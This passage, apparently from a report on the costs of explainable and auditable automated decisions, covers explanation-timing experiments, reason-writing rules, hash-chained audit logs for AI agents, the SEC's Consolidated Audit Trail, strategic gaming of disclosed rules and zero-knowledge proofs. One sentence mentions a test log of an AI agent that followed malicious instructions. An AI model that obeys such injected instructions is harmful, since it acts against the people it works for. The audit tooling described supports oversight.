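Explanations would use up only about 2.5 percent of what automation saves. If analysts had to review every transaction from the data alone, at 79 seconds each, staff time would cost 88 cents per transaction. When they use the model and review 14.7 percent of transactions, staff time costs about 8 cents per transaction.

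That comparison assumes easy transactions would take analysts as long as difficult ones. If an analyst could approve an obviously good purchase in 8 seconds, automation would save only about 12 cents per transaction, and explanations would use up about a sixth of that. Most of the gain would remain, but a merchant would have little reason to pay for explanations that didn't improve decisions.

### Experiments with more people

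Larger experiments usually recruit members of the public online, who are easier to find than fraud analysts but have less skill and less at stake. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (2025), Guo, Wu and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants guessed alone, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's estimate. Some saw no explanation, some saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with highlights on the facts that gave the model useful information people had missed.

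The highlights helped when the model used information that participants lacked. One of the two models used two facts whose meaning the researchers had disguised from participants. With that model, participants' average error fell by 6.9 percentage points with highlights, compared with 5.9 points with ordinary SHAP and 6.0 points with no explanation. On a $200,000 house, the one-point difference between highlights and SHAP is about $2,000. The other model used only facts that participants understood, and with it their error fell least with highlights, by 5.3 points compared with 6.2 with SHAP and 6.3 with no explanation. Ordinary SHAP did no better than no explanation with either model, much as in the second fraud experiment.

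Guo and colleagues found no significant increase in time with the highlights. The average session lasted between 21.3 and 23.3 minutes in all six groups. But this isn't strong evidence that reading explanations takes no extra time, because each session also included the 12 unaided guesses. An extra 12 seconds per house, as in the fraud experiment, would have added only 2.4 minutes. In one group, the middle half of participants took between 13 and 32 minutes, so a 2.4-minute increase could easily go unnoticed.

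Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by a language model. Their 320 participants judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income exceeded a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three-quarters also saw a written explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

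Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People who read the neutral explanations followed the model more often than people who saw only the prediction, whether the model was right or wrong. Response times were much longer with the extremely persuasive explanations, but they varied a lot, and Marusich and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they hadn't planned the comparison.

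The experiment also undercounts reading time. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and timing started only after the last word appeared. With the delays the researchers used, a 100-word explanation would take about six seconds to appear. A bank that timed its loan officers this way would leave out much of the paid time they spend on explanations.

Other designs give staff less to read. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six interfaces for planning meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants each. Participants answered every question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six additions, such as a written explanation, a question to think about or the AI's level of confidence.

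When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had originally got right if the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 mistakes if it was right. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, and it tied for lowest on the researchers' estimate of how much information each interface gives people to process.

That estimate doesn't measure time, but a confidence level is clearly quicker to read than a paragraph. The paper is less helpful on the longer explanations, because written ones led to better decisions according to its summary, but visual ones did according to its results section. The groups were also small, so the ranking of the six designs could change in a larger experiment.

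### When staff have to work out the reason themselves

Removing explanations doesn't necessarily save the time they take, because staff may then have to work out for themselves why the software disagrees with them. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied how radiologists at a major US hospital dealt with opaque advice from AI tools. Radiologists in three departments used the tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer or assess the age of a patient's bones. A field study is better suited to showing how such work unfolds than to measuring how many minutes unexplained advice adds.

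Unexplained decisions could also take up time, though. Suppose a tool flags a scan as suspicious after the radiologist has read it as clear, and gives no reason. She can spend time examining the scan again, comparing it with earlier ones or asking a colleague, or she can ignore the tool, in which case the hospital has paid for advice it doesn't use. A mark on the part of the image that triggered the warning might let her settle the question in seconds.

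The second fraud experiment gives a rough idea of how much time analysts' doubts can take. When analysts saw only the score, they escalated 2.2 percent of cases. At ten minutes each, these escalations accounted for 13 of the 51 seconds in the average review. An explanation that resolved half of those doubts would save between 6 and 7 seconds per case. That would offset the time needed to read a short explanation, but not one that takes 12 seconds. The three explanation methods in the experiment did not resolve any of the doubts.

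### When only disagreement requires a reason

Staff also have to write reasons, and the rules on when to write them can change their decisions. Suppose a bank lets a loan officer accept the software's recommendation with one click but requires a written reason to reject it. If each reason takes five minutes and she rejects 100 of 1,000 recommendations, she spends 8.3 hours writing. Giving a reason for every decision would take 83 hours, so requiring one only for rejections looks efficient.

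The rule also makes agreeing the cheaper choice for the officer. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, c the time it takes to write a reason, and B the amount of her own time she would give up to get the case right. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gains her B, and rejecting a correct one loses her B. She rejects only if p × B − (1 − p) × B is greater than c, which simplifies to

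p > ½ + c ÷ (2B)

If a reviewer can reject a recommendation without writing reasons, she rejects any that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If writing reasons takes 5 minutes and she would give up 20 minutes to get the case right, she rejects only when she is more than 62.5 percent sure the recommendation is wrong. If she would give up only 5 minutes, perhaps because her manager counts how many cases she closes, she never rejects a recommendation.

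The bank then can't tell what its rejection rate means. If officers reject 3 percent of recommendations, the software may be right 97 percent of the time, or the officers may be avoiding the paperwork. This also matters legally in the European Union, because an officer's click on "agree" out of convenience is weak evidence that a human was meaningfully involved in the decision.

A bank has good reasons to ask for more explanation from an officer who disagrees with the software. The software's reasons are already on file when she accepts its recommendation, but only she knows why she refused an applicant it favoured. US rules require the refusal letter to describe the factors she actually considered. Her reasons may also help the bank find faults in the model. If the software is usually better than the staff, discouraging officers from overruling it could reduce errors, although the bank would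 then be paying for reviews that rarely change anything.

The bank can meet most of these aims without favouring agreement. It could ask the officer to pick the deciding fact from a short list, whichever way she decides.

| Rule, for 1,000 reviews and 100 rejections | Staff time | Extra time to reject |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for rejections only | 8.3 hours | 5 minutes |
| Written reason for every decision | 83.3 hours | None |
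| One fact from a list for every decision, at 10 seconds each | 2.8 hours | None |

In this invented example, the short list takes a third as long as the one-sided rule and removes the incentive to agree. But it produces a less detailed record, and officers might start picking the first item out of habit. The bank could deal with that by asking for a fuller reason in a random sample of cases, as long as the software selects the cases before the officer decides and she has to give the reason whatever she decides. She would still have to write a full reason whenever she refuses someone on grounds that aren't on the list.

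### Explanations that staff can check quickly

To save time, the merchant's analysts wanted explanations that they could easily check against the rest of the data and compare with their team's usual reasons for a decision. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been. One suggested putting all the important facts in a single window, so that nobody would have to scroll through the whole transaction.

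A list of contributions may be particularly unhelpful in the review band. A score near the middle often means the evidence is mixed, so the analyst may read three reasons to suspect fraud and three reasons not to, without learning which ones to believe. Showing her the one or two facts that could settle the case, with links to the underlying records, would probably help more. For a loan officer, one such fact might be a missed payment that may belong to someone with the same name as the applicant.

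The operator can also limit when reviewers read explanations. A loan officer could record her own view first and open the explanation only if the score conflicts with it. If that happened in 20 percent of the cases she reviews, an explanation that takes 12 seconds to read would add an average of 2.4 seconds per case. Recording a view first also takes time, and she would miss cases in which she and the model are both wrong.

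Guo and colleagues tested another way to decide what to show, which is to highlight facts that people tend to overlook. To produce these highlights, an operator needs past decisions that staff made without seeing the model's output. Many lenders would have such decisions from before they automated, and others could have staff decide a few hundred cases this way. The work does not increase with the number of automated decisions, but the operator would have to repeat it if the model or the staff changed much.

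Operators can test a design on their own staff before they adopt it. A small team can randomly assign each case to be shown with the score alone, with an explanation or with a fake explanation, and mix the three throughout the day so that practice doesn't distort the result. The team should time each case from when it opens until someone makes the final decision, including any time a senior colleague spends on it. The test also needs enough cases. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that 500 cases per condition gave them an almost 70 percent chance of detecting a slowdown as large as the one they found.

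## The cost of recording every decision

A lender can wait to explain a decision until someone asks, but it has to record the decision when the system makes it. It has to record every decision because it can't know in advance which ones applicants will dispute. The hypothetical lender set aside a tenth of a cent per decision for this.

### What the record has to contain

The audit trail for the car-loan application needs six kinds of information.

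| Information | For this applicant | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Her income, years in her job and missed payments, as the model received them | The credit bureau may have corrected its file since |
| Model version | Version 7 | The current version might give her a different score |
| Settings | The thresholds of 600 and 660, and the values that replace missing facts | A score of 610 means little without the thresholds |
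| Output | 610 points | A rerun proves nothing without the original score |
| Human actions | A loan officer read the file and refused the loan | Otherwise the software seems to have refused it |
| Time | When each step happened | The officer may have decided before a document arrived |

The bank needs to store each version of the model only once. If the model is a points table or boosted trees, an auditor who runs the stored inputs through the stored version should get 610 again.

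An outside provider's language model is harder to rerun, because the provider may change or withdraw it. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling other software. The recorder can replay a run using the model's stored answers instead of calling the model again. A separate evaluation of an earlier release, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), replayed ten tasks without contacting the model. Only two ran to the end, because the recorder couldn't yet return stored responses from the other software. A bank would have the same problem if it kept its model's output but not the credit bureau's report.

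A reviewer also has to find the relevant steps. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) links each recorded step to the earlier steps it relied on, so a reviewer can trace a loan refusal back to the score, and from there to the credit report and the application form. A loan officer's approval is also recorded as a step, linked to whatever she approved.

### How a hash chain exposes a changed record

An operator that keeps its own records can alter them. A *hash chain* makes alterations detectable. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any amount of data into a short code called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, but changing a single digit gives an unrelated one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64-character hashes.

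The software calculates each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses an agreed starting value for h(0). The table shows three records with invented four-character hashes.

| Record | Stored hash | Hash if the score in record 2 becomes 590 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Income $42,000, two missed payments | 7c1e | 7c1e |
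| 2. Model version 7 gives 610 points | b904 | e3d7 |
| 3. Loan officer refuses the loan | 25fa | 91c0 |

Suppose that after a complaint, an employee changes the score from 610 to 590, so that the refusal looks automatic.

1. If he changes only the score, a check of record 2 gives e3d7, which doesn't match the stored b904.
2. If he also replaces b904 with e3d7, record 2 passes. But the hash of record 3 depends on the hash of record 2, so a check of record 3 now gives 91c0 instead of the stored 25fa.
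3. If he replaces 25fa as well, every record passes, and the bank's own files no longer show that anything happened.

Rewriting a longer chain takes little more effort. Nakrani's software took about four seconds to record 100,000 events, so an employee with access to the whole file could rebuild it that quickly. But he can't change a copy of the hash 25fa that an auditor outside the bank already holds, and the rewritten chain won't match it. The auditor doesn't need the records, so the bank can send only the hash and reveal nothing about its applicants.

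Nakrani's software detected all 2,000 alterations in his tests, but none came from an attacker who rebuilt the rest of the chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) altered a log of 10,000 records at ten different positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last record, which has no successor to reveal the change. It also missed every case in which an operator kept two versions of its history, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the versions with hashes published earlier exposed all of these cases.

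Bindschaedler and colleagues group records into batches and publish one hash per batch on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that 100,000 records in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 to process on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the same fees, a bank that published one hash a day would pay about $2,500 a year on the main network and less than a dollar on the cheaper one. The bank could still rewrite a day's records until it published that day's hash.

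A bank and its supervisor don't need a blockchain if they can agree on someone to hold the hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that a timestamping service may then be cheaper and simpler, and that storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. They consider a public ledger worthwhile mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party.

### Why percentages mislead

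Nakrani found that recording one event in the chain took 22.42 microseconds (millionths of a second), about 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds it took to add the same event to an ordinary list in the computer's memory. The ratio is large mainly because adding to a list takes almost no time.

In *ProvLight*, Rosendo, Mattoso and colleagues (2023) tested two older recorders on small devices with slow processors. One of them, ProvLake, added about 0.3 seconds to each task, which lengthened half-second tasks by 57 percent but five-second tasks by only 6 percent. The table compares these results with those from the newer recorders.

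| Test | Time without the recorder | Time added | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave, one event | 0.24 µs | 22 µs | about 9,200% |
| Agent Flight Recorder, artificial events | 20.3 µs | 27 µs | 134% |
| Agent Flight Recorder, real coding tasks | 2.4 µs | 14 µs | about 580% |
| NovaFabric, short call | 11.5 ms | 0.41 ms | 3.6% |
| NovaFabric, longer call | 102 ms | 0.51 ms | 0.5% |
| ProvLake, half-second task | 0.5 s | 0.28 s | 57% |
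| ProvLake, five-second task | 5 s | 0.30 s | 6% |

The largest percentage comes from one of the shortest delays, and the longest delay is an increase of only 6 percent. The Agent Flight Recorder added less time to the real tasks than to the artificial ones, but the percentage was four times as high for the real tasks. The "time without the recorder" is the time taken by a plain list in Nakrani's figures, by ordinary logging in those of Bindschaedler and colleagues, and by the work being recorded in the NovaFabric and ProvLake figures.

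Recording a credit decision with six steps would take 0.13 milliseconds at Nakrani's speed. That is half the 0.27 milliseconds that Tolay's boosted trees took for one prediction, but about 0.1% of a language model call that takes 100 milliseconds. In either case, recording a million decisions adds 135 seconds of computing, which costs about 19 cents on a computer that rents for $5 an hour.

Typical times can also leave out occasional delays. Bindschaedler and colleagues aimed for less than a millisecond per record, and most records took well under that. But about one in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the software then had to close a batch and sign the transaction for the blockchain. They expect a real system to send the transaction in the background.

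### Paying once or paying for every decision

NovaFabric's full recording mode adds a fixed delay averaging 4.56 seconds to each run of a program, plus 0.41 to 0.55 milliseconds per call. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces part of the fixed delay to the recorder loading other companies' software to monitor it, even when the program never uses that software. Loading it only when needed cut the time for one simple program from 2.1 seconds to under half a second.

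If a bank started a new program for each of a million applications, this fixed delay would use 1,267 hours of computing, or about $6,300 at $5 an hour. Every applicant would also wait an extra 4.56 seconds. If the bank instead started the program once a day and left it running, the delays would total 28 minutes a year and the calls would add nine minutes, assuming one call per application. The computing would then cost about $3.

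HAIDL-X, which records conversations with an AI programming assistant, does more work for each record. Taufer, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data*, used it in a university course with 35 students. HAIDL-X collects the student's code and any error messages, builds the request to the language model and saves the exchange in a database. These steps added at most 25 milliseconds to the model's response time. The delay grew with the number of simultaneous requests, but saving the exchange typically took only 1.4 milliseconds.

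Most of these figures come from developers testing their own software, often on a single computer with artificial tasks. Rosendo and colleagues tested the two older recorders in a paper that presents their own faster one. None of the tests involved a lender. But even if recording took 100 times as long as in Nakrani's test, it would cost the invented lender only about $19 a year in computing. The benchmarks exclude the staff time needed to install a recorder and connect it to the bank's other systems. That time could cost much more, and it belongs in F, the fixed cost in the formula.

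### Recording after the answer

A system can avoid even these short delays by putting the information in a queue, sending the decision, and letting another program write the record and calculate the hash afterwards. Rosendo and colleagues found that sending messages in groups of 50 cut ProvLake's overhead on half-second tasks from 57 percent to 2.4 percent. Overhead was still 95 percent on a very slow network, so grouping doesn't help much when the connection can't carry the data.

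However, a crash can destroy records still waiting in the queue. The hypothetical lender makes a decision about every 32 seconds on average, so if it saved its records every ten minutes, a crash could erase up to about 19 of them. Those decisions would remain in force, but the lender couldn't reconstruct them.

The operator also has to choose what happens when the recorder fails. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent continue and notes the failure, so a fault in the recorder can't stop the work. If a system instead refuses to decide without a record, a full disk could halt every loan application. A sensible compromise for a lender is to save the application number and the essential facts before answering and add the rest later. Comparing the numbers of applications, decisions and records each night would reveal any gaps.

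A card payment system with a limit of 50 milliseconds has a good reason to record decisions in the background, but a lender with 30 days to send a notice can easily wait the millisecond or two that a write takes.

### Storage, privacy and deletion

Storage is cheap because the records are small. The Agent Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for ordinary logging, so six events take about 3 kilobytes. The typical HAIDL-X record is 4.5 kilobytes, and 95 percent are under 62 kilobytes. If the invented lender needed 62 kilobytes for every decision and kept each record for the 25 months that US rules require for consumer applications, it would hold about 129 gigabytes. At an illustrative $0.02 per gigabyte per month, that would cost $31 a year. Long documents, recorded phone calls or several backup copies would add to this, but the cost would have to rise about thirtyfold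 to reach the lender's $1,000 logging budget.

Privacy is harder to manage. A log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision contains much of what a thief would want to know about an applicant. Nakrani's software can store a document's hash instead of the document, which later proves which version the system used. But the bank still has to keep the document somewhere to be able to repeat the calculation. Hashing alone also does little to protect short facts, because someone who knows that a hash represents a salary can try every plausible salary until one matches, unless the bank adds a secret random value before hashing.

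Deleting an old record from the hash chain looks the same as tampering, so Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the personal details in separate encrypted files and put only the files' hashes in the chain. Destroying a record's key makes its details unreadable and leaves the chain intact. But in their design the software can recreate that key from the key for its batch, so the bank has to destroy or replace the batch key too. The researchers leave open whether this counts as erasure under the GDPR.

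Retention duties can also block deletion. If a court orders a company to preserve records for one case, NovaFabric currently postpones erasing everyone's personal data until the order ends. Seyedkazemi Ardebili plans to limit the delay to the records the order concerns.

### What an intact log can leave out

A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the records since the outsider received the hash, but not that they were true or complete when they were written. If the bank records an income of $24,000 instead of $42,000, the chain preserves the mistake. With NovaFabric, anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record that later checks won't detect.

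In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's evaluation, NovaFabric recorded every expected call to the language model and to the tools connected through a standard interface. But across ten test tasks, its records contained about 65 percent of the types of evidence each task should have produced. The rest belonged to categories it didn't yet capture. In a bank, a similar gap could be an unrecorded phone call in which the loan officer learned something that changed her mind.

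Even a complete record may not explain the decision. It can show that the model received 518 variables and returned a refusal, but the bank still has to compute which variables mattered. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out a language model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and because providers may prohibit logging it. They record the action the model proposed, any rule used to check it, and who approved it.

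Organising the record well can save time later. In one test, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one safety check in the log of an agent that had followed malicious instructions. A text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured records found the right one immediately. An investigator who spent a minute on each of the 79 matches would need over an hour, though a mature logging system would probably do better than the simple one tested.

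### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The most expensive audit trails combine records from many companies. The US Consolidated Audit Trail collects data on orders and trades in shares and options. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), required it after the "flash crash" of 2010, when nearly $1 trillion of market value vanished for a few minutes. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the SEC has since used the data to prosecute an alleged $47 million scheme to trade ahead of other investors' orders.

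The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took almost 14 years to build, the securities industry association SIFMA (2026) told the SEC in a letter. By the end of 2022, construction had cost $518 million, almost eight times the original estimate, according to InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire*. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) reports that annual operating costs were estimated at $55.8 million in 2016 and budgeted at more than $248 million for 2025 and about $156 million for 2026.

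Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the CAT. In 2023 the SEC allowed the exchanges to pass all their CAT costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the arrangement on 25 July 2025. According to Katten's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, the court ruled this way because the exchanges could shift the whole bill to brokers while keeping control of the budget, and because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* reports that a two-year interim arrangement now splits the fee for each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. In January 2026 Citadel Securities asked for a refund of $119 million in earlier fees (Corso, 2026, *Citadel Securities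 Lobbies SEC For $119M CAT Fee Refund*).

Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) lists cost-saving changes to the system, which the SEC approved on 27 March 2026. The operators may delete data older than three years, take longer to process data and stop providing some search functions. They also no longer have to produce preliminary links between related orders unless a regulator asks. Together with changes allowed the year before, the SEC expected these to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. Most of the changes approved in 2026 concern combining, searching and storing data after firms have reported it. A lender that keeps its own records has much less of this work, because it doesn't have to trace an application through dozens of other companies.

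At $248 million a year, CAT would cost more per record than the hypothetical lender's tenth of a cent only if it received fewer than 248 billion records a year. It almost certainly receives far more, since one order can produce several records as firms pass it on, change it or cancel it. But the $248 million covers only CAT's central budget, not what brokers spend on preparing their reports.

Privacy was another objection, and the SEC has permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to CAT. SIFMA proposes a secure system through which regulators could ask who was behind a trade after flagging it for review. This would keep most identities out of the central database but add a step to each investigation.

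On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking direct control of CAT and paying for it with money from Congress, which would move the central costs from the industry to taxpayers. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same information and, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, keep it for at least three years. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that comments are due by 25 January 2027.

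None of these amounts measures a delay in trading. Firms have until the next morning to report to CAT, so an order doesn't wait for the central database. But they must capture the details and an accurate time as they handle the order, which could add some microseconds. That would be trivial for a lender but might matter to a firm that competes on speed. The disputes of 2025 and 2026 centred on money, control and privacy. Only timings from inside the firms' trading systems could show whether the recording slows them down.

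## Disclosure, gaming and proofs that keep the model secret

An audit trail can stay inside the bank, but explanations and audits reveal something about the model to outsiders. This could help applicants cheat and competitors copy the model. Keeping the model secret, though, makes the bank's decisions harder to check.

### How people game a known rule

Suppose an online shop gets 10,000 orders a month, 100 of them fraudulent. Its staff check every order over $500 and recognise every fraudulent one. Then 60 of the thieves who used to place large orders learn about the limit and start placing $499 orders.

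| | Before thieves know the limit | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest orders that staff check | 500 | 500 |
| Frauds that staff stop | 80 | 20 |
| Frauds that get through | 20 | 80 |
| Share of checks that find a fraud | 14% | 4% |

The shop loses another 60 × $499 = $29,940, or about $3 per order, and still delays the same 500 honest customers. Large orders stopped being a sign of fraud once thieves had a reason to order less.

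In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) connect gaming to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They point out that people have reason to alter a variable whenever the better treatment they would get is worth more to them than the effort or expense of changing it. Weak signs that are easy to change therefore attract more gaming than facts that are hard to change or close to what the system is meant to measure, such as income in a credit decision.

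The shop could make its rule safer to publish by checking orders from new accounts instead of large orders. A thief who can resell $499 worth of goods for $300 will shrink his order to avoid a check on large ones, since doing so costs him nothing extra. He won't pay $350 for a stolen account with years of honest purchases to avoid a check on new accounts, because he would lose money.

The shop could also check a random 5 percent of orders under the limit. This would add 474 checks a month and stop only about four of the 80 frauds, but the shop would learn that fraud had moved to smaller orders.

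### Cheating and real improvement

Some people respond to a published rule by becoming better customers. Suppose a lender's model predicts that 12 percent of people with a large credit card balance will default, compared with 8 percent of people without one. An applicant who learns this might pay off her balance from savings and become a safer borrower. Another might pay off his balance with a loan from his brother just for the week the credit bureau updates its file, which would give him the same better score without changing his risk.

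The lender can't tell the two apart from their files, but it can compare how people like them repay. If 8 percent of recent payers default, the improvement was real. If 12 percent default, the score has become wrong for them. A rate of 10 percent would suggest a mixture. Honest changes can also make the score wrong. If large balances predict default only because they are common among people with unstable jobs, paying off the debt may not make someone with an unstable job much safer to lend to.

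### When secrecy causes more mistakes

Researchers in *strategic classification* study how to make decisions about people who adjust their data in response. Their results support secrecy less than operators might expect, because people also respond to rules they have to guess.

Suppose applicants with a true score of 660 or more are good risks, and anyone can add up to 20 points with little effort. If the bank announces a pass mark of 680, good applicants add the points they need and get their loans. Someone with a true score of 650 can reach only 670, so the bank refuses them. The bank makes no mistakes, although good applicants with true scores below 680 have to make some extra effort. If the bank keeps the mark of 680 secret and applicants believe it is 660, someone with a true score of 665 adds nothing, and the bank wrongly refuses her.

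*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the error rate when users have to learn the rule for themselves, minus the error rate when the operator reveals it. A positive value means secrecy increases the error rate.

Two other papers consider operators that make decisions repeatedly. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025), people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much older rules count. In some conditions, secrecy multiplies the worst-case limit on the operator's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 10 if γ is 0.9. The actual number of mistakes wouldn't necessarily increase that much.

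*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) concerns operators that choose among rules at random. If people learn which rule was drawn before they respond, the operator's extra mistakes, compared with using the best single rule throughout, can shrink toward zero as a share of all decisions. If the draw stays secret, in some cases the extra mistakes continue at a steady rate. The operator gains more here from being able to predict how people will respond than from hiding the draw, although randomness usually works better when it is hidden from an opponent.

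That assumption is more plausible for a bank, which may know roughly how far applicants can push up their scores, than for a shop, which doesn't know what thieves will try next. The theory therefore supports openness better in ordinary lending than in cases of organised fraud.

An operator can also reveal part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies operators that announce a set of possible rules, such as a pass mark between 660 and 690, instead of the exact rule. The operator chooses the exact rule and the announced set together, because the set affects how people respond.

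### What would count as evidence from practice

An operator can't use these mathematical results to estimate how many of its applicants would change their data after disclosure. Kroll and colleagues name tax audits and airport screening as areas where rules may have to stay partly secret, because tax cheats and terrorists would otherwise evade detection. Their argument is plausible, but it is based on incentives, not on a measurement of what an agency lost by publishing its criteria. Secrecy can also be incomplete. They cite a 2015 newspaper article that listed features of tax returns that trigger US tax audits.

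Researchers could use SCHUFA's public score to measure gaming in lending. If people learn to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay, borrowers with a given score should default more often as knowledge of the formula spreads. Researchers would need to allow for changes in the economy and look for the increase mainly among borrowers who score well on the criteria that are easiest to manipulate.

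### What Dun & Bradstreet has to explain

Trade secrecy was central to an Austrian dispute over a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) in case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused the contract to a customer called CK because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

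An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this wasn't an adequate explanation. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, so CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the formula, the value assigned to each of her data points, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He thought she should also get a list of the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

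The CJEU required Dun & Bradstreet to explain to CK, in a way she can understand, which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't refuse on the ground that its calculation is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

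For the car-loan applicant, such an explanation might be: "With one fewer missed payment, your score would have been 640 instead of 610." It reveals the effect of one missed payment in her case, but not the whole table. So the ruling doesn't generally require a company to publish its model. Bauer and colleagues read the ruling slightly more broadly and think disclosure could in principle extend to a model's learned parameters, if that helped the person understand and contest the result.

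If the company believes that the necessary information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it has to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a member state to settle the question in advance for every case.

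This can be slow and expensive. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the first court decision, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court still had to decide the dispute. But much of that delay and expense came from contesting the duty. If a company gives a clear explanation that reveals no secret, nobody has to weigh the interests.

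### Letting someone check without publishing

Even individual explanations can reveal a model if people compare them. Suppose a score is a starting value plus three variables, each multiplied by a weight. Four applicants who know their exact data and scores can usually work out the starting value and all three weights. With 518 variables, it would take 519 applicants whose files differed enough. A competitor would learn much less from letters that list only the main reasons. Bauer and colleagues warn lenders that anything they reveal to customers is unlikely to stay confidential for long.

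The alternatives to publication let different people check different things.

| Method | Who sees the model | What someone can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the applicant | Nobody outside the company | Whether the stated facts are correct | She can't tell whether others faced the same rule |
| Disclosure to an auditor | The auditor | The model, its data and its results | The auditor could leak it, and the public has to trust the auditor |
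| Secure hardware | Nobody outside the company | Whether the agreed software ran | Everyone has to trust the hardware maker |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody outside the company | Whether a stated mathematical claim is true | Producing the proof can take a long time |

Bauer and colleagues propose a variant of confidential disclosure in which a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies produces reports that explain the scores. Many applicants could then share the cost of understanding a model, although someone would have to pay the intermediary and supervise it.

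*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes how US banks send validation reports, and sometimes the model and customer data, to examiners and outside validators. Every new recipient could leak them. Secure hardware avoids this by running the check inside a protected part of a processor, at nearly normal speed. Uddin and colleagues concede that this is faster and simpler than cryptographic proof today, but object that attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt have broken the protection on Intel processors.

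### How a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof work

Kroll and colleagues compare a *cryptographic commitment* to a document in a sealed envelope. The bank uses its model file and a secret key to compute a short code, much like the hashes in an audit trail. The code reveals nothing about the model, but the bank can't later pass off another file as the original. A court that receives the file and the key can check whether they match the code.

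A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a committed file has some property without opening the envelope. For a loan, the procedure has five steps:

1. Before taking applications, the bank publishes commitment A to its model.
2. When the applicant applies, the bank makes commitment B to her data and commitment C to the result.
3. It computes a proof that the model in A, applied to the data in B, gives the result in C.
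4. She or an auditor checks the proof without seeing the model.
5. If there is a lawsuit, the court can order the bank to open all three commitments.

If A is the same for every applicant, the bank can't have used a harsher model for some of them.

A toy calculation shows how anyone could check a hidden sum. Suppose an applicant gets 3 points for her income and 4 for her job, and the bank wants to prove that she has 7 points without revealing the two parts. It hides each number of points, x, with a random number, r:

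commitment = remainder when 2ˣ × 3ʳ is divided by 23

| | Points, x | Random number, r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Job | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The bank reveals the commitments 12 and 18, the total of 7 points, and the total of the random numbers, 8. The auditor multiplies 12 by 18 to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. She calculates 2⁷ × 3⁸ = 839,808, which also leaves 9, so the total is right. If the bank had claimed 8 points, the second calculation would have left a remainder of 18. She still can't work out the points for income, because every possible number of points could produce the commitment 12 with the right random number.

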